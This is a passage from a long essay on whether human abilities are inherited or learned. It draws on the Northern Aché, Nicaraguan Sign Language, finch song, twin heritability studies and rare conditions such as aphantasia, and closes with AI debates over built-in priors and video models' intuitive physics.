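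The evidence comes from a single group, as ScienceAlert notes, and the Northern Aché may lack occasions to dance rather than knowledge of how to dance. Patel and von Rueden (2021) had already argued that collective music is far from ubiquitous in small-scale societies, and that theories of why music evolved are incomplete without an explanation of this variation. *Why Collective Music-Making is Sometimes Rare*, which Hill co-wrote, compares the Aché with the Tsimane, the Ayoreo and the Tuvans. How much music people make together seems to depend mainly on how large and how religious their joint activities are. In all four societies people make some music together at important events, or once did, and the researchers count this in favour of theories that music evolved to bind groups. A lack of large ceremonies could explain why the Northern Aché don't dance, but not why they lack lullabies,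 since babies cry in small camps too.

A people without dance may have kept the abilities that dancing requires. Honing (2025), in *Musical Animals*, separates music, which is a cultural product, from musicality, the capacity to perceive, make and enjoy it. He cites experiments on newborns, including one from 2009 in which he and István Winkler's team played a drum rhythm to sleeping babies and recorded a distinct brain response when a strong beat was missing. Hill's observations can't show whether Aché newborns respond the same way, but if they do, their society could have lost dance while each member kept a sense of the beat.

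### Deaf children with no language to copy

Nobody saw the Northern Aché reinvent dance, but children who have no language to copy do start to build one. Most deaf children have hearing parents. If a child can't hear speech and her family doesn't know a sign language, she has no language to learn. Such children usually invent their own gestures, which researchers call home sign.

In the 1970s the psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues began filming deaf children in the United States whose parents wanted them to learn to speak and lip-read. The children had stable gestures for actions and things and combined them in a fairly consistent order. For example, a child might point at an apple and then make her gesture for eating. In 1998 Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander compared four American children with four in Taiwan. The two groups' gesture sentences resembled each other more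 than they resembled the gestures of the children's own mothers.

The children therefore can't have taken this structure from their mothers. They did have some material to work with, because hearing people gesture as they talk. Home sign also remains much more limited than a full language. The child's family may understand her, but they rarely learn to use her system themselves, so she has nobody to learn from.

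Schools in Nicaragua brought home signers together. Before the 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with other deaf people. In 1977 a new school for special education in Managua took in about 50 deaf children, and by 1983 that school and a vocational school together had more than 400 deaf pupils. The teachers tried to teach spoken Spanish and lip-reading, with little success, but the children gestured to each other in the playground and on the bus, and their gestures grew into Nicaraguan Sign Language. Younger children arrived each year and learned it from the older ones.

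The psychologist Ann Senghas has studied the language since its early years. In 2004 she, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek published the best-known experiment on how it changed. They tested 30 deaf signers, ten from each of three cohorts that had entered the community at different times, and ten hearing Spanish speakers.

1. Each person watched a cartoon in which a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball goes wobbling down a steep street.
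2. The person then told the story. The signers signed it, and the hearing people spoke and gestured.
3. The researchers checked whether people showed the manner of movement (wobbling or rolling) and its direction (down) in a single motion or in two separate ones.

The hearing people combined the manner and the direction in a single gesture, and signers of the first cohort mostly did too. Signers of the second and third cohorts mostly made a separate sign for each.

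Separate signs look less like the event, because the cat rolls and descends at the same time. But a signer with a separate sign for rolling can combine it with any direction, even if she has never seen that combination. The same compositionality emerged in the simulated chains of learners. The first cohort did not switch to the new system as adults, although they met younger people who used it. Senghas and Marie Coppola had found something similar in 2001 when they studied the use of space in grammar. Signers who had arrived young and in later years led that change.

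Children evidently contribute something that isn't in the language they see. Their contribution might be specific to language, as Chomsky would expect, or a general habit of breaking complicated things into reusable parts. The later cohorts also had a richer language to start from and more people to talk to, so the difference between cohorts doesn't come only from what children inherit.

### Finches that restored their species' song

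Researchers can raise songbirds with no song to copy. A young male zebra finch normally learns his song from an adult male, and females don't sing. In 2009, Olga Fehér, Ofer Tchernichovski and colleagues reported an experiment in which they started a line of singers from a bird that had never heard a song.

1. They raised males without letting them hear a singing male. As adults, these birds sang an abnormal song, with irregular rhythms and some notes that went on too long.
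2. Each of these males then became the only tutor of a young male in a soundproof chamber.
3. When the pupils grew up, they tutored other young males, and so on.
4. The researchers also started a small breeding colony in isolation from other finches, with an untutored male as its founder.

In both settings the young birds imitated their tutors but changed certain features, and the changes accumulated. Within three to four generations, the songs were close to those of normal zebra finches. None of the pupils in the chambers had heard a normal song, and no females were present to reward one kind of singing over another, so the changes must have come from the way young males learn.

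Lorenz would have classed the song as learned, because a bird raised without it sings badly. The classic deprivation experiment stops after one generation, so it can't show what the learners' biases can do over repeated rounds of learning. The result also fits the mathematics of transmission chains, in which the first speaker's influence fades and the learners' prior remains.

The finches, however, had a song to build on, because pupils could copy the founder's poor song and improve it. The deaf children in Managua could likewise build on one another's gestures. Later generations of Northern Aché might have elaborated even a crude dance in the same way, but apparently none survived. Home signers come closest to starting from nothing, but they have a pressing reason to invent signs, because a child needs to make herself understood every day. Parents have less need to invent singing, because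 they can calm a baby in other ways, such as tickling.

### Could culture build imitation and mindreading?

Finches and signers can restore a tradition only if they can learn from each other. Most psychologists have assumed that natural selection supplied the main abilities people use to do this. In her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*, the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues instead that imitation, mindreading (working out what other people think and want) and perhaps language are products of culture. In her view, children learn these ways of thinking from the people around them, as they learn to use tools.

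In Heyes's account, babies inherit powerful general abilities to learn associations, remember things and control their attention, along with slight biases toward faces and purposeful movement. Gerrans (2023) explains in *Cecelia Heyes's Cognitive Gadgets* that both Heyes and evolutionary psychologists think adults have specialised mental mechanisms. Evolutionary psychologists think genes specify these mechanisms and culture triggers them, whereas Heyes thinks culture builds them.

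To imitate a movement, a person has to match the sight of it to the feel of making it. Heyes argues that children learn these matches one at a time, with help from mirrors and from other people's instructions. Part of her evidence comes from mirror neurons, brain cells in macaques that respond both when the monkey grasps something and when it sees another individual do so. Some of them also respond to the sound of someone opening a food container. It is hard to see why natural selection would have supplied that link, but a monkey could easily learn it. Heyes and her colleagues have also found that people can learn to respond to a movement with a different one about as readily as they learn to copy it. This finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because adults can learn to override many unlearned reactions. Still, experiments on newborn imitation have a poor record, so nativists have little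 evidence against her account.

Nicaraguan Sign Language offers a test of her view that children learn mindreading largely from talk about minds. In a study published in 2009, Jennie Pyers and Senghas tested signers twice, about two years apart, using picture stories about people with mistaken beliefs, such as someone who doesn't know that another person has moved his toy. In the first round, the first-cohort signers were in their twenties but had few signs for thinking and knowing, and they did worse than the younger second cohort. By the second round, many of the older signers had learned more such signs, and they did better. The study had fewer than 20 participants, but it is striking that healthy adults had trouble with a task that most hearing children pass by the age of five.

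The main nativist reply is that children end up knowing more than their surroundings could have taught them, which philosophers call the poverty of the stimulus. For mindreading, nativists cite experiments that track where infants look. An infant sees a person watch an object being put in one place, and then sees someone else move it while that person is away. When the person returns, infants tend to look at the first place, as if they expected her to search where she wrongly believes the object is. Infants that young can't have learned this from conversation.

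Heyes answers that an infant could simply associate the person with the place she was last looking at. Gerrans notes that critics find such explanations messy and ad hoc, because each experiment needs its own. In 2021, however, a team that included two of the original researchers repeated the best-known infant experiment in two laboratories, and neither reproduced the result.

The nativist reply is more convincing for language. Gerrans mentions that Mandarin-speaking and English-speaking children interpret certain sentences with "not" and "or" the same way, although ordinary speech seems to give them little help. Heyes's supporters respond that nobody has shown that the speech children hear is too poor to learn from. That response is harder to sustain for home signers, who had hardly any linguistic evidence and still produced an order of gestures that their mothers did not use. Language is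 therefore the least plausible gadget of the three abilities, and Heyes's own "perhaps" seems right.

### Why reading is a warning

Heyes uses reading as her model of a gadget. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until the last few centuries most people never learned to read, so natural selection has had no real opportunity to shape genes for reading. Yet practised readers have a small patch on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere, the visual word form area, that responds more strongly to written words than to most other images. It lies in nearly the same place in people who read English, Hebrew or Chinese. Damage to it can leave a person unable to read fluently but still able to speak and write.

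The patch is specialised, and anatomists can predict where to find it, so someone who knew nothing of the history of writing might well conclude that it was an inherited organ for reading. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene, Laurent Cohen and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil, including some who had never learned to read and some who had learned as adults. The patch responded more to text in people who read better. In those who couldn't read, it still responded to other images, such as faces.

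The patch may end up in the same place because of wiring that exists before a child learns to read. In a study published in 2016, Zeynep Saygin and colleagues scanned children at age five, when they could not yet read, and again at eight. Each child's brain connections at five predicted where the word area would appear by eight. Genes may well influence those connections, but they don't specify reading. A fixed location therefore doesn't by itself show that a brain area's function is inherited, and this caution also applies to the areas that respond to faces.

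Turner argues that genes can't attach a drive to a learned concept because nobody can predict where in the brain the concept will form. The location of the patch also weakens that premise. Written words are learned, yet the brain handles them in a fairly predictable place, and people blind from birth use much the same area to read Braille. Recognising a written word is, however, very different from understanding death.

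Reading is weaker evidence for Heyes's wider case. It proves that a learned ability can look innate, but not that imitation or mindreading is such an ability. Children usually need years of deliberate teaching to read, and whole societies have managed without reading, whereas every known society has imitation and hardly anyone deliberately teaches it.

### How to test for the inherited part

When a behaviour disappears and nobody revives it, whatever people inherit was not enough to produce it in their circumstances. They may still inherit something that makes the behaviour easy to acquire, and researchers can test this by letting them see it. Bellmann, Witt and Hoeschele (2026) apply a version of this test in *Musical capacity was present in Homo sapiens 135 thousand years ago*. They infer the date in their title because even the human populations that separated earliest share the basic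 components of musicality. A population from one of those early branches would count against the date if it lacked a component and could not acquire it. The Northern Aché do not count against it, because they sing and have joined in the missionaries' church singing.

People can learn to read, so being able to learn something is weak evidence of an inherited predisposition for it. A better test is whether they learn it more readily than something similar that nobody thinks is inherited. Cook and Mineka made this comparison with monkeys' fear of snakes and of flowers. Their laboratory monkeys feared neither before the films, so a survey at that point would have missed their inherited readiness to learn a fear of snakes.

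Spontaneous return is stronger evidence, provided that the learners had no hidden model to copy and that other forms would have worked just as well. If two isolated peoples both rediscovered how to make fire by rubbing sticks together, the physics of friction would mostly explain it. But a finch could have copied its tutor's long notes unchanged, and a home signer could have put the gesture for the action before the gesture for the thing, so the form that returns must come from the learner. Researchers would still have to find out whether the learner inherits a bias for this particular task or a more general one.

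Missionaries have become more active among the Northern Aché, and Singh and Hill note that dance and lullabies may have reached them since Hill's fieldwork ended in 2020. If so, anthropologists could conduct another test by recording whether parents adopt singing to their babies more readily than other new customs.

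## Is what every society has also what every person has?

A society can have shamans, warriors and musicians even though most of its members are none of these, so something found in every society may involve only a small minority of people in each one.

Suppose each person in every society independently has a 2% chance of having some trait. The chance that nobody in a society of 500 people has it is 0.98<sup>500</sup>, or about 1 in 24,000. If all 186 societies in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample were that size, the trait would almost certainly occur in every one, even though about 98% of people lack it.

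Specialists also depend on other people's reactions. A shaman needs patients who find a trance convincing, and a singer needs listeners. The members of a society may therefore all respond to a behaviour in the same way even if few or none of them perform it. For example, the Northern Aché may all have a sense of the beat although none of them dances.

An individual universal may hold only at certain ages. Brown gives the example that children everywhere learn language with a skill that adults lack, so an adult who struggles with a foreign language is not an exception.

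### Why complex machinery should be the same in everyone

In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue that although people differ genetically, they must all share the same complex mental machinery. They compare the mind with the stomach, which differs in size and shape from person to person but has the same basic design in everyone.

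1. A complex adaptation, such as the womb, needs hundreds or thousands of genes that work together.
2. In sexual reproduction, a child receives a random half of each parent's genes. Variants that worked together in the parent are therefore often separated in the child.
3. If only some people carried each of the necessary variants, hardly anyone would have the full set.
4. Natural selection can't preserve a mechanism whose parts so rarely come together.
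5. A complex adaptation can therefore last only if nearly everyone carries all the genes for it.

If a mechanism needs ten variants, and each person has an independent 50% chance of carrying each one, the chance of having all ten is (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024. If a woman has one copy of each and the father has none, their child also has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of inheriting all ten. The table shows how common each variant must be for most people to have a working mechanism.

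| Share of people with each variant | Have all 10 | Have all 100 | Have all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | Practically nobody | Practically nobody |
| 90% | 35% | 1 in 38,000 | Practically nobody |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

These figures exaggerate the problem, because they treat every part as indispensable. Everyone carries some faulty variants, and most bodies work anyway.

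Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the argument to a wider audience in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). In his example, if six genes each occur in 10% of people, only one person in a million would have all six. So, he writes, there can't be mutants like the X-Men, with elaborate powers that other people lack. He adds that complex adaptations evolve one gene at a time. If gene B is useful only to people who have gene A, then A must be nearly universal before selection can strongly favour B.

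A reader of the essay objected that this last requirement is too strict. If A occurs in 20% of people and B does no harm to the rest, B still has a fifth of its full advantage and can spread. The objection is correct about how an adaptation starts, but the arithmetic in the table still applies once many genes depend on one another.

The argument also has to explain why people differ genetically as much as they do. Tooby and Cosmides attribute much of this variation to parasites. Bacteria and viruses go through many generations in a human lifetime, so they adapt to the proteins of the body they live in, and a child whose proteins differ from its parent's is harder for them to infect. They compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, one built of wood, one of brick and one of stone. The residents can use all three in the same way, but termites from the wooden house can't eat the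 other two.

Whole populations don't seem to have different designs either. Tooby and Cosmides cite estimates that 85% of human genetic variation lies within local populations. Populations differ mainly in how common each variant is, and much less in which variants they have.

### Which differences the argument permits

People can still inherit differences of degree. Suppose everybody has the same mechanism for aggression, but some people's genes make it easier to trigger. A short temper would then be heritable, while the mechanism would be universal. The philosopher Buller quotes the psychologist David Buss's conclusion that heritable differences are unlikely to be "differences in the presence or absence of complex adaptive mechanisms".

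Sex differences are also compatible with the argument, because men and women have nearly all the same genes. A single gene on the Y chromosome, SRY, normally starts male development by switching between two programmes that everybody carries. Yudkowsky allows for different emotional make-ups only between the sexes, and only where selection has pushed them in opposite directions.

The environment can act as a switch too. Diet determines whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen, and nest temperature determines an alligator's sex. Tooby and Cosmides expect human psychology to rely more on such cues than on genetic switches, because cues let people respond to the situation they are in. They suggest, for example, that a man might become jealous more easily if his wife is more sought-after than he is.

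This makes the theory harder to test. According to the theory, someone who never encounters signs of infidelity may have the whole mechanism for jealousy and never feel jealous, so a survey that found such people would not refute it. To test it, researchers have to predict which circumstances will produce jealousy, then compare people who have encountered them with people who have not.

Selection can also keep several variants of a gene in a population. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease, so selection keeps both this variant and the ordinary one where malaria is common. Other variants are an advantage only while they are rare. For example, predators learn to look for the most common colour of prey, so prey with unusual colours are more likely to survive.

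Some of Yudkowsky's readers suspected that personality works this way, with uncommon types doing well because they are uncommon. The recombination argument doesn't exclude this. If many genes each make a person slightly bolder, no single gene is necessary, and shuffling them produces people who are more or less bold. But the argument does make it unlikely that a rare type of person has a complicated mechanism that other people lack.

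Even that has exceptions in other species. Most male ruffs, a kind of wading bird, defend a territory. Others share those territories without defending them, and a few look like females and mate by stealth. In 2016 two teams traced these types to an inverted stretch of chromosome containing about a hundred genes. An inversion like this largely prevents recombination, so offspring inherit the genes as a block. Tooby and Cosmides had considered such linkage and found no evidence of it on that scale in humans. Nobody has since found a human personality type with a comparable basis. That is a fact about our species, though, since the ruff shows that sexual reproduction doesn't rule out such types in principle.

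The argument is therefore good evidence that if a mental ability is a complex adaptation, nearly everyone should have the machinery for it. It can't show that any particular ability is such an adaptation. Yudkowsky cites facial expressions as a striking confirmation, because he says they indicate the same emotions in every known culture. The results from the Himba and the Trobriand Islanders make that a poor example, at least for recognising emotions.

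### What heritability measures

Heritability is the genetic share of the differences between people, so it also depends on how much their surroundings differ. This makes it an unreliable way to find out which abilities are inherited.

If genes and environment each contribute 4 units of variance to height, its heritability is 4/8, or 50%. If every child then gets enough to eat and the environmental variance falls to 1, heritability rises to 4/5, or 80%, although nobody's genes have changed.

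Genes that everyone has contribute nothing to the differences between people. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that haemoglobin and the capacity for language, like having two legs, have a heritability of zero. They also treat high heritability as a sign that a trait is not an adaptation, because selection tends to remove the less successful variants. This is a rough guide at best, since biologists have found substantial heritability in animals even for traits closely tied to how many offspring they have.

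Heritability also doesn't measure the effect of anything in the environment that everyone shares. Nearly all children in Sweden grow up hearing recorded music, so hearing it can't explain why one Swede enjoys music more than another, even if it makes all of them enjoy music more.

Researchers usually estimate heritability from twins. Identical twins have nearly the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the variants that differ between people. If twins are alike only because of genes whose effects add up, the correlation between fraternal twins should be half that between identical twins. If growing up in the same home also makes them alike, it should be more than half.

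*Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment* (Bignardi, Wesseldijk and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 9,169 Swedish twins aged 37 to 64. The twins filled in the Barcelona Music Reward Questionnaire, which asks how much pleasure people get from music, for example through emotion, movement or company. Scores correlated at 0.55 between identical twins and 0.24 between fraternal twins. The fraternal correlation is within the margin of error of half the identical one (0.275), so the researchers found no sign that a shared home had made the twins alike. They estimated heritability at 54%. The remaining 46% covers experiences that twins don't share and measurement error.

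Genes seem to influence how much people enjoy music in particular, not just how accurately they hear it or how much they enjoy things in general. The researchers also tested how well the twins could tell melodies, pitches and rhythms apart, and asked how strongly they respond to rewards in general. About 70% of the genetic variance in music enjoyment was independent of both. These results don't mean that 54% of anyone's enjoyment comes from their genes, or that natural selection favoured enjoying music.

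Heritability like this is common. In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues pooled fifty years of twin research, covering 17,804 traits in 2,748 publications and more than 14 million pairs of twins, many of them counted in more than one study. They found an average heritability of 49%. For 69% of traits, the twins' resemblance was consistent with additive genetic effects alone. Few of the twins came from Africa, Asia or South America, so the average describes people in fairly similar, mostly wealthy societies. The method also assumes that parents and others don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. If they do, the estimates are too high.

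### Miller's objection to shard theory

Turner, who argued that genes can't locate learned concepts in the brain, and Quintin Pope are the two main developers of shard theory. According to the theory, a person's values are learned decision-making habits, each activated in particular situations. They develop from a fairly simple inherited reward system, in brains whose circuits start out largely random. Pope and Turner hope that understanding how people acquire values will help researchers give AI systems the values they intend.

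In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that this is close to a blank-slate theory and that behaviour genetics contradicts it. He lists dozens of heritable values and preferences, including food preferences, religiosity and political values, which he puts at about 40% heritable. He also argues that if genes only set up a simple reward system before birth, their influence should fade as children learn. Twin studies often find that it grows. Heritability estimates for intelligence, for example, rise from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

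Pope replied that shard theory is about how genes influence values and doesn't predict any particular heritability. He would have guessed a heritability of about 50% for a typical value. Reward systems can differ between people, and they affect what people learn throughout their lives.

Byrnes explained the rise with age in a similar way. Suppose a girl has a reward system that would make authoritarian ideas attractive to her, but she has never heard any. As an adult she reads more widely and chooses her own company, so she is more likely to come across such ideas and like them. Her genes then influence her politics more than they did in childhood, even though they contain no political ideas.

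Miller also thought Turner's argument would rule out too much. Genes build a spine without scanning a finished one, so he saw no reason why they should have to locate a finished concept. But genes build the spine in the same place in everybody, whereas Turner's problem arises because each person learns the concept of death for herself. Miller assumed that genes could build such a concept the way they build a spine, which is the point in dispute.

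Miller's own list is the best evidence that heritability can't show whether natural selection built a trait into the genome. The list includes voter turnout, self-employment and compulsive internet use, none of which natural selection could have built in. Genes must influence them through something more general, such as restlessness or a taste for risk. Religious and political values could be heritable in the same way.

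In the discussion under Miller's essay, one reader objected that heritability can't support his conclusions. Miller asked what other measure of genetic influence the reader would prefer, and the reader had none to offer. Probably no single number would be enough. Heritability studies show that people differ in their values partly for genetic reasons, which is a serious problem for the view that upbringing explains all such differences. To find out whether genes specify a value, researchers need experiments on how it develops, like those on monkeys' fear of snakes.

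### People who lack a supposed universal

If everyone shares the same machinery, we need to explain why some people lack a common ability. People with musical anhedonia, for example, get little pleasure from music, although they hear it normally and enjoy other things. *White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia* describes an extreme case, a person called BW, who scored 5.89 standard deviations below the comparison group on the Barcelona questionnaire. On a second questionnaire, about physical pleasures in general, BW's answers indicated a lack of pleasure on 91% of the questions about sound but only 22% of the others, which is within the normal range. BW's lack of pleasure therefore seems to extend to sounds other than music.

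Most people researchers give this label are much less unusual. In *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged*, Romkey, Matthews and colleagues (2025) first selected people who scored 65 or lower on the questionnaire, because earlier studies had found that about 10% of people score that low. They then excluded anyone with poor pitch perception, marked depression or a general lack of pleasure, which left 17 of the 204 people they tested. Researchers can't use a cut-off like this to measure how common the condition is. The Swedish twins averaged 71 with a standard deviation of 14, so roughly three in ten of them would have scored 65 or lower.

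Romkey and colleagues played short piano patterns to these 17 people and to 17 others of similar age, sex and musical training. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of pleasure or the urge to move, though the researchers had expected the first group to report less pleasure and an equally strong urge to move. With so few people, the study could reliably detect only a large difference, but the result suggests that some people who get little from music in daily life can enjoy a rhythm, perhaps because it makes them want to move.

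Aphantasia, the inability to form mental pictures at will, is better measured. In 1880 Francis Galton asked people to picture their breakfast table and was astonished that many of the scientists among them said they saw nothing. They had assumed "the mind's eye" was a figure of speech. In 2022 Carla Dance and colleagues gave a standard imagery questionnaire to about 1,000 people not recruited for unusual imagery. Of these, 0.8% reported no mental pictures at all, and a further 3.1% reported only dim or vague ones.

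Physical measurements suggest that people differ in their mental imagery, not just in how they describe it. Most people's pupils shrink slightly when they imagine something bright. In 2022, Lachlan Kay and colleagues found no such change in a group of people with aphantasia, although their pupils reacted normally to bright pictures. Many people with aphantasia see images in their dreams, so they may be able to form mental images, but not voluntarily.

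Complete insensitivity to pain from birth is so rare that researchers know it from individual families rather than from surveys. In 2006 James Cox and colleagues described six children from three related families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain. They could feel touch, warmth and pressure. All had injured their lips or tongue by biting them. The researchers first heard of the condition through a boy who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms. He died before he turned 14, after jumping off a roof.

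The team traced the condition to mutations in a single gene, SCN9A. The gene codes for a sodium channel that injury-detecting nerve cells need to send signals. The recombination argument allows for such exceptions, since one broken part can stop a complex machine. The children's injuries show why natural selection keeps these mutations rare.

The patient S.M. feels little fear. She has Urbach–Wiethe disease, an inherited disorder with only a few hundred published cases, and it destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. In 2011 Justin Feinstein and colleagues took her to an exotic pet shop, walked her through a haunted house and showed her frightening films. She had told them she hated snakes, but in the shop she held one for over three minutes and repeatedly asked to touch the more dangerous ones. The researchers saw no sign of fear in any of the three settings.

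Two years later the team asked S.M. and two other patients with the same damage to inhale air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. All three panicked. So the amygdala isn't necessary for every kind of fear. It seems to matter most for recognising dangers outside the body.

A single healthy adult without mental imagery refutes the literal claim that everyone has it. Defenders of a universal can reply that they meant typically developing people. That reply is fair if they have independent grounds for calling someone atypical, such as a broken gene or a brain lesion. They have no such grounds for aphantasia, the lack of mental imagery, because most people who have it are healthy and many never notice. Excluding them would make the universal true by definition. Forming mental pictures at will is better described as a near-universal among people.

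Exceptions are weaker evidence about what is innate. S.M.'s case shows that fear of snakes depends on the amygdala, but not that the fear evolved. Damage to the brain's word area can also destroy the ability to read, which is learned. BW's case shows that people can lose the pleasure of music separately from other pleasures, but that doesn't require an inherited system for music. Nor do exceptions prove that an ability is merely learned. The children in Pakistan could not feel pain, though the ability to feel it is surely as innate as anything in human psychology.

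### Personality among the Tsimane

The recombination argument suggests that people share mechanisms that vary in strength from person to person. It doesn't necessarily follow that people everywhere vary in the same ways, though personality research appeared to show that they do. In questionnaires, people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves energetic, and researchers use a statistical procedure called factor analysis to find the few dimensions that best account for such patterns. In many countries they found the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. However, nearly all the participants could read, and most lived in towns.

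In 2013, Gurven and colleagues gave a translation of a standard 44-item personality questionnaire to 632 adults among the Tsimane, many of whom can't read. Answers that should have correlated under the Big Five often did not. The researchers found only two dimensions, which they called prosociality and industriousness, and each combined items from several of the Big Five.

Poor measurement might produce such a result. In 2019 Rachid Laajaj and colleagues examined surveys of nearly 95,000 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries and found that questions meant to measure the Big Five often failed to do so in face-to-face interviews, partly because some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. But Gurven's team had corrected for this tendency and still didn't find the five dimensions. They also had 430 people rate their husbands or wives and got much the same result.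 Translation problems are harder to rule out, but the result doesn't seem to come only from how the Tsimane answer questions about themselves.

A possible explanation is that a society's range of occupations affects which traits go together. In a city, an outgoing but careless person may do well in sales, while a shy and careful person may become an accountant. Tsimane adults all have to produce food, raise children and get on with a small number of neighbours, so the same combination of traits may benefit all of them. A 2017 comparison of 55 countries by Aaron Lukaszewski and colleagues found that the Big Five traits were more strongly correlated with one another in less complex societies, as this explanation predicts.

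If this explanation is right, the Tsimane could have the same underlying mechanisms as everyone else, and their way of life would determine how the differences combine. But the five dimensions fitted no better among Tsimane who had more schooling or spoke better Spanish. That counts somewhat against the explanation, unless those people still lived much as their neighbours did.

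## Do AI systems need inherited knowledge?

Researchers choose what an artificial neural network starts with, so they can test how well it learns without some of that built-in knowledge, which they can't do with a child. If a network with very little built-in knowledge could learn what infants know by seeing what infants see, the case that infants must have inherited that knowledge would be weaker. The question also matters to AI developers, who have to decide how much knowledge to build in.

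Every neural network starts with a prior, which may lie in its architecture, its starting weights or its training objective. The dispute is therefore about how much that prior should contain and who or what should supply it.

### The bitter lesson and its critics

In 2019 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published an essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He looked back over 70 years of AI research, including work on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each of these fields, researchers built their own understanding of the subject into programs, which helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computing power later overtook them. He advised researchers to stop building in human knowledge.

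The psychologist Gary Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, replied that Sutton's examples came from closed-ended tasks such as games and speech recognition, whereas common sense is open-ended. He wanted AI systems to have explicit internal models of people, objects and the relations between them. As part of his evidence, he cited the language model GPT-2, which answered "seventeen" when asked how many frogs were on a log after two of the original six left and three others joined. This evidence is weaker now because today's language models routinely answer such questions correctly, and developers achieved this largely through Sutton's approach, using more data and computing power.

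Another of Marcus's examples has held up better. A simple network is trained to output the same binary number it receives. All the training numbers are even, so they end in 0. When given 1111, the network typically returns 1110. A person would copy the number correctly, because she assumes that the last digit works like the others. The network lacks this assumption because it has separate connections for each digit. A network that used the same connections for every digit would copy 1111 correctly. A learner has to assume something to go beyond its data, and the assumption that all digits work alike is much more general than knowledge of frogs or logs.

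Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argues that AI relies mainly on learning, while animals rely on innate structure and are no better at learning than machines. In a 2019 article, he argued that training a network corresponds to evolution and individual learning combined. If so, a network's need for far more data than a child doesn't show that it learns badly, because its training also has to supply what the child inherited through evolution.

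Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) try to satisfy both sides in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. They point out that no animal starts from a random network, and suggest giving AI systems an inheritance through two nested loops.

1. A set of numbers acts as the genome. It sets up a learner with one system that learns by watching, one that learns by acting, and a controller that decides when to use each and what to learn from.
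2. In the inner loop, the learner spends a lifetime in a simulated environment. The first two systems change as it learns, while the controller stays fixed.
3. In the outer loop, a fitness function scores the whole lifetime, and the "genome" changes so that later learners score higher.

People would design only the environments and the fitness function. A search would find the learner's inherited structure, so Sutton's objection to hand-built knowledge would mostly not apply. The search would be difficult to run because each lifetime gives it only one data point, and Dupoux and colleagues expect it to need millions. They think fully autonomous learning systems are probably decades away, so the proposal is not yet evidence that an evolved starting point works better.

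### Do video models learn that objects persist?

Two of the three, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yann LeCun, had earlier worked on *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025), which argued against building in one specific kind of knowledge. The study tested V-JEPA, a network that has no built-in representation of objects and learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. V-JEPA predicts its own abstract description of the hidden part rather than the pixels. It learns that description at the same time, so it can leave out details that are impossible to predict.

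The researchers borrowed the violation-of-expectation method from infant research.

1. They used pairs of videos that differed in one respect. In one video, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again, and in the other it never does.
2. At each moment the network predicted its description of the next frames from the frames so far. The researchers measured how far the prediction was from the description of what actually came next, and called this the network's surprise.
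3. The network was right about a pair if its surprise was greater for the impossible video.

On IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, V-JEPA judged 98% of pairs correctly, while untrained networks scored close to the 50% expected by chance. A smaller version trained on 128 hours of tutorial videos still scored over 70% on every property tested. Garrido and his co-authors concluded that a general learning method can acquire intuitive physics and that core knowledge doesn't have to be hardwired.

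The result is impressive, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. The 128 hours count only distinct video. The network trained on the equivalent of 30 years of video, so it must have processed each hour about 2,000 times. The researchers also chose the number of past frames that gave the best score for each property. V-JEPA could handle only three or four seconds of video at a time. It did well on object permanence but did not reliably beat untrained networks on solidity or collisions. In Spelke's theory, infants expect objects to be solid as well as permanent, so the network acquired at most part of what the theory attributes to infants.

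A harder test, IntPhys 2, gave much worse results. Its scenes are more realistic, the camera moves, and objects are hidden in more complicated ways. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) used it to test four networks, including one they had trained on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras on the heads of three small children.

| Test | Learner | Training video | Correct (chance is 50%) |
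|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | V-JEPA | About 15 years, mostly tutorials | 98% |
| GRASP | V-JEPA | The same | 66% |
| InfLevel | V-JEPA | The same | 62% |
| IntPhys 2 | V-JEPA | 128 hours of tutorials | 54% |
| IntPhys 2 | VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | Children's head cameras | 53% |
| IntPhys 2 | V-JEPA 2, a later version | Over 1.7 million hours | 52% |
| IntPhys 2 | V-JEPA | Children's head cameras | 50% |
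| IntPhys 2 | Human adults | – | 96% |

Neither a huge amount of video nor the kind of video a child sees made much difference. Su and colleagues suggest that a learner may also need to act, since children can compare what they see with how they just moved. The researchers acknowledge that SAYCam contains far less than a child sees, and that average surprise is a noisy measure.

The networks may also contain information that the surprise measure misses. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) instead applies probes, which are simple classifiers, to the internal activity of video models. On IntPhys 2, every video model and video encoder scored between roughly 55% and 68%, which is better than the surprise scores but far below human performance.

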